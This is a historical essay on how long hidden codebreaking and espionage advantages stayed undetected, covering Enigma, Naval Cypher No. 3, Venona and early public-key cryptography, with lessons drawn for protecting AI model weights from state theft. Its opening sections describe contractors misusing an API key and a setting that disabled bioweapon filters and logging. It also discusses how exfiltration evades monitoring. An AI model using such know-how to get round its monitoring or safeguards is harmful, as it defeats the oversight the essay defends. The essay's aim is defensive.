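# How long hidden intelligence advantages last, and what that means for the security of AI model weights

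## What a hidden intelligence advantage is and how its length is measured

A hidden intelligence advantage is a way of learning another party's secrets without that party knowing. States have gained such advantages by breaking ciphers, planting microphones, recruiting clerks and, more recently, breaking into computer networks. The advantage is most useful while the victim is unaware of it, since a victim who finds out can change the cipher, sweep the room or dismiss the clerk. It is hard to establish how long victims usually remain unaware, because the people who know the dates have good reason to keep them secret.

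Companies that build advanced AI have a direct interest in how long hidden intelligence advantages last. Their most valuable possession is their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A lab that has monitored its systems carefully and seen no sign of theft still has to decide how much that should reassure it when an adversary's best methods are secret.

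Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an assurance of this kind in a risk report in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at outside vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that nobody had taken model weights. That finding is easy to believe, since such a key lets its holder query a model but gives no direct way to copy it. But the access had stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The report also described a separate lapse, in which a software setting had switched off both the biological-weapons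 filters and the logging on contractor traffic for eleven months. Anthropic wrote that discovering this lapse made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

Contractors with a stray key are far less capable than a top-tier adversary, meaning one of the few state services that can run the most capable espionage operations, using methods the public does not know. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect model weights. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and only six of the 32 were government security staff. If the claim is even roughly right, the public cases are a poor guide to what such a service can do.

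### Cryptanalytic and access advantages

A cryptanalytic advantage is the ability to read encrypted messages without being given the key. Britain had one over Germany in the Second World War, when its codebreakers read German radio messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. An access advantage is a hidden position inside the target, such as a bug, a cable tap, a spy or malicious software. A program that secretly records everything an employee types is a small modern example.

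Codebreakers can intercept radio messages and work on them at home, so the victim has nothing to find and may at most notice that the enemy seems suspiciously lucky. An access advantage relies on something that a search can find, such as a microphone in a wall, a spy who has to attend meetings, or malicious software on a machine, provided the searcher knows roughly what to look for. Intruders into computer networks are harder to find when they start from a zero-day, a software flaw that has no fix because the software's maker does not know about it.

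The danger to an AI lab comes mostly from attackers gaining access, rather than from codebreaking. RAND's study lists 38 ways an attacker might get model weights, and few of them involve breaking a cipher. Most depend on people, premises, equipment or faulty software. All of them aim at exfiltration, the copying of data out of a protected system without permission. Encryption still helps, because a thief who steals only an encrypted file cannot use it. But a computer ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who already controls the right machine may not need to break any encryption.

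### Ciphers and keys

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only the intended recipient can read. The method is called the cipher, and the key is secret information that determines how the cipher works each time it is used. The Enigma machine implemented a cipher, and its settings were the key. Two operators with the same machine could read each other's messages only if they used the same settings. Careful designers assume that the enemy will eventually capture the machine or learn the method, so they make security depend entirely on keeping the key secret.

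An attacker can always try every possible key, but whether that is practical depends on how many there are. A modern key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and a key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Cryptanalysis is the search for a quicker method, such as using a regularity in the cipher or a careless habit among its users to rule out most keys without trying them. Outsiders cannot see that such a shortcut exists, so users can count the possible keys correctly and believe they are safe when somebody else has found a way to skip nearly all of them.

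For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages needed the same key, which had to be delivered in secret beforehand. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, removed that need by giving each recipient a matching pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the key the recipient publishes, but only the key the recipient keeps private can decrypt it.

### Working life, time to discovery and time to disclosure

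The length of a hidden intelligence advantage can be measured in three ways, all starting from its first use. The working life ends when the advantage stops yielding secrets, the time to discovery ends when the victim learns of it, and the time to disclosure ends when the public does. A writer who says an advantage "lasted twenty years" may mean any of the three.

For Enigma, the working life, the time to disclosure and the time to discovery differ widely. Britain began reading the traffic in 1940 and continued until the war ended in 1945, a working life of about five years. Disclosure is usually dated to 1974, 34 years after the reading began, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had supervised the distribution of the decrypted messages, published *The Ultra Secret*. The time to discovery is harder to fix. The German forces that relied on the machine surrendered without having established that the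 enemy was reading their traffic, so in the strict sense the victim never found out. Veterans and the successor states found out in 1974 at the latest.

Even these figures depend on the chosen start date and on who is counted. Polish codebreakers first broke Enigma around 1932 and gave their techniques to the French and the British just before the war. Counted from then as a single Allied advantage, the ability to read Enigma had a working life of 13 years and a time to disclosure of 42 years. At least one outsider also learned the secret before it became public. A British author came across it while researching a book published in 1964, and agreed to keep it.

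The endings can come in any order. A company may replace its servers routinely and remove an intruder's software without anyone having noticed it. A government may find a leak and keep quiet, out of embarrassment or to feed the eavesdropper false material, in which case discovery precedes disclosure by years. Sometimes the victim learns of the spying from the newspapers. When a lab reports no sign of theft, this means only that it hasn't discovered one. It may be that nobody took anything, or that an upgrade happened to lock out an intruder who had already finished the theft.

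Even specialists can easily confuse one length with another. RAND writes that most advanced persistent threats, well-resourced intruders who settle into a network, go on for years before they are discovered. It cites an earlier RAND study of how long zero-days last. The age of a software flaw differs from dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before being detected, because an intruder may arrive late in the flaw's life or leave early. RAND's statement may well be true, but the study it cites did not measure dwell time.

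### What a copy of the weights is worth

An AI model begins as an architecture, an arrangement of calculations containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs enormous amounts of data through these calculations and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. RAND put the computing cost of training at a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. Someone who has the weights avoids the cost of training. RAND names only two other requirements: the computing power to run the model, and the architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

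Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay about the race to build more capable AI, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". If someone steals a copy, the lab's original still works, and the only trace of the theft is whatever the lab's logs and network monitors happened to record. RAND cites two leading models that leaked and could not be recalled, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, though it treats one of the two cases as arguable. Both leaks came to light because copies appeared online, but a state intelligence service would have no reason to post its copy.

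China would have reasons to want a stolen model. In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic (2026) said the most dangerous possibility was a model trained in secret for China's army to use in drones and for its Ministry of State Security to use in surveillance and repression. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial stake in the subject, but the uses it lists are plausible, and a stolen model could serve them without the cost of training. Situational Awareness adds a motive specific to AI, which is that a country that had fallen behind could use a stolen model to help build the next one, if the model can do AI research itself. In 2024 the essay conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China, but that concession is now out of date. By August 2026, The Next Web reported, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production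 codebases.

Stealing a model's weights is different from distillation, which has had more public attention. Distillation means capturing a model's outputs and training a different model on them (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The new model is an imitation, and making it requires sending the original a great many questions, which the lab can log and count. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation tactics (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The warning is good evidence that Chinese companies want what American models can do, but it doesn't show whether anybody has copied the weights.

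RAND's Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, describe how strong an attacker a lab's weight security should withstand. SL5 means protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. The rating comes from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

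### Continuing access and a single theft

An eavesdropper must keep intercepting an enemy's messages because new orders are worth more than old ones. This means keeping a tap in place or working out each new cipher key as it comes into force, and every further day is another chance for something to go wrong. Acting on the intelligence adds to the risk. Britain attached special units to its field headquarters to control who saw the Enigma decrypts, because careless use could have shown the Germans where the information came from. The victim can also cut off the eavesdropper's access, even unknowingly, by changing the cipher or moving to another building.

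A thief copying a model's weights needs hidden access only until the copy is complete. That access may last only days, but the copy stays useful until newer models overtake it, and a lab that discovers the theft a year later cannot take the copy back. Using the copy doesn't have to reveal anything either, because a state can run the model on its own computers, where the lab cannot see it.

How long old wiretaps and codebreaking successes lasted is therefore not a direct guide to how long a theft of model weights would stay hidden. A wiretap that ran for ten years could have been discovered on any day of those ten years, while a theft that is over in a week has less time to be noticed, which should make it harder to discover. But the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, whereas a spy's best secret may fit on a slip of paper, and RAND expects the size of the weights to make unauthorised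 copying easier to monitor or prevent. Which effect is stronger depends on how closely the lab watches its outgoing data and how patient the thief is.

A lab would need to know the detection probability, which is the chance that it would have noticed a theft by a given date if one had happened. If victims discovered three in ten comparable thefts within two years, the detection probability two years after a theft would be 30 percent, and the other seven victims would feel as safe as a lab that had lost nothing.

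An intruder can combine the two. Labs keep replacing their models, and an intelligence service that has stolen one will want its successor. Situational Awareness quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed China was getting "nightly downloads of all American AI research and code". Research and code change daily, unlike finished weights, but he was describing continuing access. If he was right, the labs had a new chance every night to notice the intrusion.

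## Broken ciphers that their users went on trusting

The German navy suspected several times during the Second World War that its enemies were reading its Enigma messages. Officers investigated each time and concluded that the machine was safe. They were more or less right in 1940, but wrong from mid-1941 until the surrender. Enough of the paperwork survives to show what they examined and where their reasoning was wrong.

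### How the Allies read Enigma

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through three wheels with scrambled wiring, into a reflector, and back by a different path to light a lamp. The right-hand wheel moved one step with every keypress and now and then turned its neighbour, so a letter typed twice usually came out as two different letters.

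A naval Enigma setting had four parts. The operator chose three of eight wheels and their order, in one of 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways. He turned a ring on each wheel to one of 26 positions, giving 26³ = 17,576 combinations, and turned the wheels themselves to a starting position, giving another 17,576. He ran ten cables across the plugboard, joining twenty letters in pairs and leaving six unconnected, which he could do in 26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) ways, or about 150 trillion. The starting position changed with every message and most of the rest changed daily. Numbers of this size gave German forces undeserved confidence in the machine, according to *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, a booklet from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

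Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, avoided trying all the settings by guessing part of the message, a guess they called a crib. Military messages are full of stock phrases, and "an expected convoy" (*ein erwarteter Geleitzug*) served as a crib in 1943. Because of the reflector, Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so a codebreaker could slide the crib along the intercepted text and discard every position where a letter lined up with itself. Each remaining position gave a list of possible pairs of original and enciphered letters, such as E becoming K at one point, K becoming T a little later, and T becoming E later still.

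Loops like this one let the codebreakers test a wheel position without searching through the plugboard's 150 trillion arrangements. Suppose the wheels are in a particular order and position, and a cable joins E to A. From the wiring of the wheels, the codebreaker can work out K's plugboard partner, then T's, and then E's again. If E's partner comes out as anything other than A, the supposition was false. With enough loops, a wrong wheel position leads to a contradiction for all 26 possible partners of E, so the codebreaker can reject it. The bombe, an electromechanical machine designed by Alan Turing and improved by Gordon Welchman, ran this test on one wheel position after another and stopped when it found no contradiction. Staff then checked the result by hand and worked out the remaining cables.

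The method required the codebreakers to know the wiring of the wheels and the navy's procedures, which they learned partly from captured material. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, a set of papers by the British submarine tracker Beesly, the German historian Rohwer and the American tracker Knowles, dates the first break into any naval Enigma cipher to May 1941, when the British seized a machine and its instructions from the submarine U-110. Boarding parties took more material from a weather ship the following month and from U-559 in October 1942. A captured key list gave the codebreakers the settings until it expired. It also let them read enough traffic to learn what German messages looked like, which gave them cribs to use after the list expired.

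Even so, they had to solve the settings again every day, and they did not always succeed. At the beginning of 1942 the Atlantic U-boats moved to a new cipher, called Triton, and Bletchley could not read their messages for ten months. During the first five months of 1943 the delay in reading them varied from nothing to ten days. Rohwer calculated that in the summer of 1941, when the British were reading messages as they came in, U-boats found 4 percent of the North Atlantic convoys. In the second half of 1942, when the British could not read the messages, a similar number of U-boats found 34 percent.

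### Hiding the source

Repeated attacks at secret meeting points would eventually make the enemy ask how the Allies had found them, so the Allies tried to supply an innocent explanation in advance. Before attacking a ship or U-boat located through decrypts, they sent an aircraft over it so that the crew would blame the aircraft. Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified NSA article about what the Germans knew, judges that this hid the role of decrypts fairly well in the attacks on Rommel's supplies and on U-boats, but that the Allies were careless about it when they raided the places where U-boats met to refuel.

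They also limited who knew about the decrypts. Knowles, who ran the US Navy's Atlantic tracking room, recalled that only three people at supreme headquarters handled Ultra, the intelligence from decrypts. Perhaps half a dozen senior officers knew it existed, and the operational commands did not. His staff used it only when another source could explain what they knew, such as a sighting or a direction-finding fix (a position worked out from the bearings of a radio signal at several shore stations). The British told more of their intelligence staff but were less willing to use decrypts directly for attacks. Knowles admitted that the Americans had once "skated on some pretty thin ice".

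### The inquiries of 1940 and 1941

In the spring of 1940 the German navy lost several destroyers and the submarine U-13. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had noticed a convoy changing course and asked whether the British had taken cipher material from U-13. Erhard Maertens, a signals officer who would soon run the navy's communications service, replied that four things would all have had to happen: the crew left the machine and its settings intact, the soluble ink on the key lists survived the water, the British worked out how the settings in use differed from the printed list, and they extracted useful intelligence in time to divert the convoy. He considered each improbable and concluded that the combination was impossible.

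This argument had two faults, which reappeared in later inquiries. It multiplied small probabilities as if the events were independent, but a crew surprised badly enough to abandon the machine would probably leave the key lists readable as well. More seriously, all four steps assumed that the enemy had captured the keys, and Maertens never considered an enemy who could read the messages without capturing them. His conclusion was still right, or nearly so, because Bletchley had not yet made a lasting break into naval Enigma, so nothing happened to discredit his method.

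By the autumn of 1941 he had more to explain. After the battleship Bismarck was lost in May, the British had rounded up seven of the tankers and supply ships sent to support it. In August they had captured another submarine, U-570. In September a British submarine had appeared in Tarrafal Bay in the Cape Verde Islands, where U-boats had arranged to meet.

Maertens led a formal inquiry that focused on what U-570 had been carrying and how much its crew could have destroyed. In a report dated 18 October, he wrote that the enemy could not currently be reading the messages. On the next page he conceded that the enemy could read them if it had found the machine and all the key documents intact, and that the danger would then last until November, when the boat's supply of keys ran out. The enemy would also have needed a keyword that altered the settings on the printed list, which commanders had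 been receiving by word of mouth since June. He thought this combination unlikely. Once again he had estimated the chance of a capture and treated it as the chance that the cipher was broken.

Maertens had better evidence at Tarrafal Bay. U-111 had given the meeting place in a radio message four days before the British arrived, and he accepted that anyone who had read it would have tried to interfere. But the British submarine HMS Clyde had sunk nothing, and he could not believe that the British would bungle so good an opportunity. He wrote to Dönitz on 24 October that the cipher did not appear to be broken. In fact, Bletchley had decrypted U-111's message, and the Admiralty had sent Clyde because of it. The ambush had simply gone badly, and Maertens took its failure as evidence that the British had not read the message. Mulligan's summary of the navy's conclusion, in *The German Navy Evaluates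 Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (1985), is that there were no problems.

Maertens was also judging a system that his own service ran. Any organisation that reviews its own security, including an AI lab, is in the same position.

### Radar, spies and the warning from Washington

By early 1943 Dönitz commanded the whole German navy, and convoys kept evading his lines of U-boats. He was suspicious because the B-Dienst, the navy's codebreaking service, was reading some of the reports in which the Allies told their ships where U-boats were. According to an account on Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, one of these reports on 18 April placed twenty submarines in one rectangle of the Atlantic, and eighteen were there.

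Dönitz asked Maertens to investigate that spring, and Maertens again concluded that the machine was secure. He pointed out that the Allied reports themselves attributed the positions to direction finding. Papers from French Resistance radio stations showed that agents were passing on the departure times of U-boats. The Germans had also recovered a radar set from a British bomber shot down at Rotterdam. It worked on a wavelength of 9.7 centimetres and could find a surfaced U-boat without alerting the crew. Dönitz accepted this explanation and wrote in his war diary that, apart from two or three doubtful cases, the enemy seemed to be getting its information mainly from airborne radar.

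These explanations were sensible, and each was partly true. The Resistance was reporting on U-boats, direction finding did work, and aircraft carrying the new radar were surprising U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. The investigators could therefore attribute every loss to one of these causes, without finding one that only codebreaking would explain. The Allied reports further misled the Germans, who treated the stated source as evidence when it was cover for codebreaking.

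In August 1943 the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, correctly warned the German navy that the Americans had been deciphering the orders to U-boats for several months and were reading all of them. The warning came through Switzerland from a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department* (2014) notes that it isn't clear whether this person was a German agent or had merely talked to Swiss officials, but according to Meyer the Abwehr regarded the source as its best in Washington. The naval staff also examined where their U-boats had been meeting and found that during part of that month Allied forces had visited every rendezvous, which was a marked change from before.

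The staff called the report "very improbable" in their war diary and ordered another careful check. The cipher security department answered that the enemy could not be reading the cipher continuously but might have recovered key material from a sunken U-boat. It ordered U-boats to use a new keyword, Andromeda.

The keyword procedure shows that the department was worried about an enemy capturing the printed list of settings. Each ship held a sealed envelope with a word inside, and when ordered to, its officers used the letters of that word to shift the printed settings. In a British codebreaker's example the word was DANZIG. D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so the operator added four to the number of each wheel. The next three letters shifted the rings, and I, the ninth letter, moved every plugboard letter nine places along. An enemy who had captured the list would need to try only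 8 wheel orders and 26 plugboards to undo this. An enemy who worked from cribs had never needed the list, so he could attack the shifted settings in the same way as any other day's.

German prisoners also tried to warn the navy. In September the captured commander of U-199 wrote home in a concealed code that the enemy had learned a meeting point from the content of a message. But he blamed betrayal, an explanation the navy already favoured. According to Meyer, naval headquarters eventually conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers for a short time in 1943, but insisted that this was possible only with captured or betrayed keys.

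### The crisis of 1944

In February and March 1944 the Allies sank two German tankers, the Charlotte Schliemann and the Brake, while they were supporting U-boats in the Indian Ocean. The area was so remote that it was hard to believe the Allies had found them by chance. The commander of U-532, who watched the Brake sink, radioed that the enemy had presumably compromised the refuellings "systematically". On the same day the German navy had reason to fear that it had lost a submarine at a meeting south of Cape Town. Within 48 hours it was sending emergency cipher settings derived from the names of crew members, which only the officers on a particular boat could work out.

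The navy then carried out an investigation that the Americans, who were reading German naval attachés' messages, described as exhaustive. The investigators reviewed German transmissions from the area, considered whether the U-boats' receivers had emitted detectable radiation, and took into account how good Allied radar was. They apparently concluded that the Allies could have found the ships by direction finding and by studying radio traffic patterns, without reading any messages. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a chapter of the US Navy's internal history, notes that the new settings would not have stopped a codebreaker.

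American codebreakers were worried enough to examine the evidence as German investigators would. They counted 48 major U-boat meetings between September 1943 and March 1944, and found that U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. Anyone doing the same count in Berlin would have seen that most meetings were undisturbed. Decrypts arrived late and ships were often in the wrong place, so the attacks were too irregular to point to a single cause. The bungled ambush at Tarrafal Bay had helped protect the secret in a similar way in 1941.

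Late in 1944 the navy assigned a young officer, Hans-Joachim Frowein, to study whether somebody could break the machine by analysis alone. Within a few months he showed that they could, given a crib of 25 letters according to one account and 50 according to Meyer. The navy decorated him and ordered new wheels, but too late to matter. Frowein had no captured British documents or new information about the enemy. The navy had asked him a different question from the one Maertens answered, and a competent analyst could answer it without such evidence.

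### Why the Germans missed it

Germany had held much of the answer since 1939. After conquering Poland, the army found decrypts of German messages and evidence that Poles had been reading Enigma for years, including the exceptionally large salaries paid to two mathematics students. The army tightened its procedures and let the matter drop. When two captured Polish officers confirmed the story later in the war, the German analyst who questioned them did not bother to get details of the method. Meyer believes the navy never heard about any of this, although he also says that naval representatives attended some of the interrogations. The armed forces high command did not know about the warning from Washington, because a Führer directive of 1940 limited what each department could learn.

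An improved wheel that would have made Enigma much harder to break was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they had concluded that Enigma was secure. They eventually ordered 12,000 of the wheels, but the war ended before the factory had finished making them.

*Search for Security*, Ratcliff's study of the surviving naval investigations, blames the Germans' flawed methods and their refusal to consider rather obvious signs. That seems fair for 1943 and 1944 but harsh for 1941, when the evidence was thin and the rival explanations were good. *Delusions of Intelligence*, also by Ratcliff, records the scale of what the Germans missed. In March 1944 alone, Bletchley worked on more than 100,000 non-naval messages and solved the keys for over half of them.

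Meyer doubts that the Germans were quite so unsuspecting. He argues that from 1943 they behaved as if they knew about a large mechanised attack on Enigma. For instance, they split their traffic among more keys and barred users from sending top-secret information over the machine. But he accepts that they never made the simple changes that would have locked the Allies out, and he infers that they never discovered the truth. The American naval history supports that inference. When the Germans handed over their U-boat keys in May 1945, their messages had still shown no sign that they believed codebreaking was possible.

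The Allied break into naval Enigma therefore had a working life of about four years, from May 1941 to May 1945, with the ten-month gap in the Atlantic. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007) reports that Germany's wartime code makers did not accept that the cipher had been broken until after the disclosure of 1974. For them, the time to discovery and the time to disclosure were the same, about 33 years. Even then the correction took a while to spread, and Rohwer (1979) lists the 1975 edition of Dönitz's memoirs among the works that still needed revising.

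### Naval Cypher No. 3

While Maertens was clearing Enigma of suspicion, the B-Dienst was reading Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British and American navies used to run the Atlantic convoys. To encipher a message, a clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and wrote down its group of digits. He then took digits from a printed table and added them to the message one by one, without carrying, so that 7 plus 5 became 2. The receiver had the same table and subtracted the added digits.

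This is strong as long as nobody uses the same stretch of the table twice. Suppose one clerk adds the table digits 7318 to the code group 2046 and sends 9354, while another adds the same digits to 5512 and sends 2820. An eavesdropper who subtracts the second from the first, again without carrying, gets 7534, which is also the difference between 2046 and 5512, because the table digits cancel out. Codebreakers call a set of messages that overlap in this way a depth. The B-Dienst had the codebook and could usually read parts of a message from a depth of three, and sometimes from a depth of two. Overlaps were common because the cipher carried most of the dispatches about convoys, and the subject matter (sailing times, routes, meeting points for stragglers) varied little from one convoy to the next.

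The Allies introduced the cipher for Atlantic use in June 1941. The B-Dienst read it throughout 1942 and by December was reading 80 percent of the messages, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. Extra precautions shut the Germans out for about two months that winter, but by February 1943 they were reading it again, sometimes seeing a convoy's orders ten or twenty hours before the convoy carried them out. Rohwer estimated that only 6 to 10 percent of their decrypts arrived in time to be useful, but that could be enough. On 18 February, U-boat headquarters rearranged three groups of submarines within half an hour, placing them across the path of convoy ON 166, and the U-boats sank 15 ships.

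American codebreakers, who were reading the German orders, suspected at once that the cipher was broken and sent their commanders a memorandum on 26 February. They couldn't prove it, because they didn't have the Allied dispatches to compare with them, and the Germans might have learned a convoy's position from a spy, a sighting or the convoy's own radio signals. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, another chapter of the American history, describes a natural reluctance to order an expensive change of cipher without certain proof. The British had recorded compromises even earlier, some in 1942, but the navies had kept using the cipher.

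The proof came in May from three German messages with an extra layer of encipherment for officers only. The Americans broke them by trying variations on "an expected convoy" as a crib. One message told two groups of U-boats where a convoy had been at a particular minute on 6 May, and gave its speed as 9.3 knots. After getting access to the convoy files, the codebreakers found a dispatch from one of the escorts in Naval Cypher No. 3. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* compares the two messages. They gave the same time and positions within about two nautical miles of each other, and the escort had reported a speed of 9.5 knots. The British had reached the same conclusion separately, and a new cipher came into force on 10 June.

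The Allies would not have learned this from their own security arrangements. In February they had the same kind of indirect evidence that Dönitz had that spring, and for three months they did little more about it than he did. A German document settled the question for them because it contained a figure that could be traced to one particular Allied dispatch. The warning from Washington had given the Germans only a general statement from a person they could not question.

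The Germans intercepted Allied messages that drew on Enigma decrypts, but the Allies disguised the source, and the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, never broke the Allies' high-grade machine ciphers. In March 1944 it came closest to proof that Enigma had been broken, when it decrypted an American estimate of the position of a submarine, U-843. The estimate came from Enigma decrypts. Headquarters asked the captain whether the enemy had seen him, and he could not recall that they had. But he had used his radio near that spot a few days earlier, so direction finding could explain the estimate.

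Even though the Allies could read German messages, they needed a German mistake to prove that their own cipher had been broken. B-Dienst rules required anyone passing on a decrypt by radio to reword it and leave out any reference to the source, because the enemy would otherwise change the cipher. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, concludes that the organisation might never have proved the compromise if the Germans had followed these rules more carefully. A victim that reads its enemy's messages can therefore discover a hidden advantage that its own defences missed, but only if it can read the right messages and the enemy is careless in writing them. For much of the period, each navy was reading the other's traffic and had not established that the other was doing the same.

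The B-Dienst's advantage had a working life of about a year and a half if it began in early 1942, or two years if it began when the cipher was introduced. The later start is more likely, because the Germans generally needed five to seven months to make good progress with a new codebook. Counting from early 1942, the time to discovery was around 16 months, although Britain had reason to be suspicious well before then. The time to disclosure was no more than about 16 years, since Dönitz described the B-Dienst's successes in his 1958 memoirs.

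### Venona

American codebreakers exploited the same weakness in Soviet messages. Soviet clerks also turned words into code groups and added digits to them, but they took the digits from one-time pads. They were supposed to use each page once and then destroy it. No amount of computing can break a pad used properly, because every message of the right length fits the intercepted digits equally well. Early in 1942, with the German army deep inside the Soviet Union, the people who printed the pads duplicated thousands of pages and bound the copies into different pads. Two clerks in different offices could then use the same digits without knowing it, which gave anyone who collected both messages a depth of two.

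The US Army's Signal Intelligence Service, a forerunner of the NSA, began working on Soviet diplomatic traffic in February 1943, in a project later called Venona. The NSA dates the first break into Soviet intelligence's encryption to almost two years later, and usable translations followed from 1946. The work was slow because the Americans had to find the matching pages among many messages and then reconstruct the codebook from guesses. The translations exposed large-scale Soviet espionage, including spies in the atomic bomb project.

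William Weisband, a Soviet agent inside the American codebreaking service, revealed the project to Moscow, probably in 1945. That was about two years after the project began and before it had produced usable translations. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also spied for the Soviet Union, learned about the results directly when he became liaison officer in Washington in 1949.

Discovery this early would have ended the advantage gained from reading Enigma or Naval Cypher No. 3. In Venona's case, the Soviet services could protect their future messages, but most of the readable traffic dated from 1942 to 1945, and the Americans already had copies of it. Moscow could still protect its agents. Philby discovered that the decrypts were leading investigators to Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy in the British Foreign Office, and Maclean fled to Moscow in 1951 with Guy Burgess, another member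 of the ring.

The Americans kept working on the messages until 1980, about 34 years after the first translations and 37 after the project began. Benson, who wrote the NSA's own account, notes that people often ask the agency why it worked for so long on a fixed set of messages. Solving one message could help with another, and a name that meant nothing in 1948 might mean something later.

Peter Wright, a retired British security officer, described Venona publicly in a 1987 memoir, but the US government released the first 49 translations only in July 1995, at a ceremony at CIA headquarters (Benson and Warner, *Venona*, 1996). That was 52 years after the work began and about half a century after Weisband had told Moscow about it. In the meantime, Americans argued over whether Julius Rosenberg, executed in 1953 for conspiracy to commit espionage, had been a spy. Prosecutors had kept the decrypts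 out of his trial to keep Venona secret, although the Soviet Union already knew about it.

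## Mathematics that intelligence agencies knew before the public

Enigma, Naval Cypher No. 3 and the Soviet one-time pads failed because of specific machine flaws and mistakes. Intelligence agencies have also known mathematics that nobody outside had discovered, which could let them attack a cipher even when people had used it correctly. This kind of advantage can end without a leak or a suspicious victim, because an outsider may discover the same mathematics independently.

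An agency's lead, meaning the time between its secret discovery and the public one, is often much shorter than the time it spends hiding that it got there first. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was two to six years ahead of the public on public-key encryption and kept quiet about it for nearly 28 years.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

In 1969 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, was thinking about the cost of delivering secret keys to military units. He had come across a wartime Bell Telephone report that described a way to protect phone calls. The listener put noise on the line and subtracted it from what arrived, so an eavesdropper heard only noise, yet the speaker didn't need to know a secret. In January 1970 Ellis wrote a paper arguing that a cipher could work the same way, but he couldn't find a practical one.

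Clifford Cocks, a number theorist who had joined GCHQ a few weeks earlier, found a method of public-key encryption in November 1973. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, keeps them private and publishes their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35, and the message 2 becomes 18, because 2^35 leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 35.

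The recipient undoes this with each prime separately, using powers calculated from both primes. Dividing 18 by 7 leaves a remainder of 4, and 4^5 leaves 2 when divided by 7. Dividing 18 by 5 leaves 3, and 3^3 leaves 2 when divided by 5. The message is therefore 2. Anyone can split 35 into its primes, but nobody has published a practical way to split a product hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer.

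In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Suppose they publicly choose the prime 23 and the number 5. One secretly picks 6 and sends 8, the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23. The other secretly picks 15 and sends 19, calculated the same way. The first then raises 19 to the power 6, the second raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get a remainder of 2, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but has to work backwards to 6 or 15, a task called the discrete logarithm problem.

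Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and the key exchange in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, devised RSA, a close relative of Cocks's cipher, in April 1977. GCHQ had led by about six years on the idea, three and a half on the cipher and two on the key exchange. GCHQ acknowledged this only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

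GCHQ gained little from its lead. The equipment of the early 1970s was too slow for the calculations, and the agency did not put the ciphers into service. Outsiders who knew nothing about Ellis's work built an industry on their own research.

### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles 64-bit blocks in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes in part of a 56-bit key, then uses fixed tables to replace small groups of bits with others. Neither IBM nor the NSA, which had reviewed the design, would explain how the designers had chosen the tables. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

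Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking such ciphers by comparing pairs of messages. The attacker must be able to get messages of his choice encrypted under the unknown key. He picks pairs that differ in particular bits and follows the difference through the cipher. Mixing in the key flips the same bits in both messages, so their difference stays the same whatever the key is. German codebreakers had cancelled out the key in a similar way when they subtracted one Naval Cypher No. 3 message from another.

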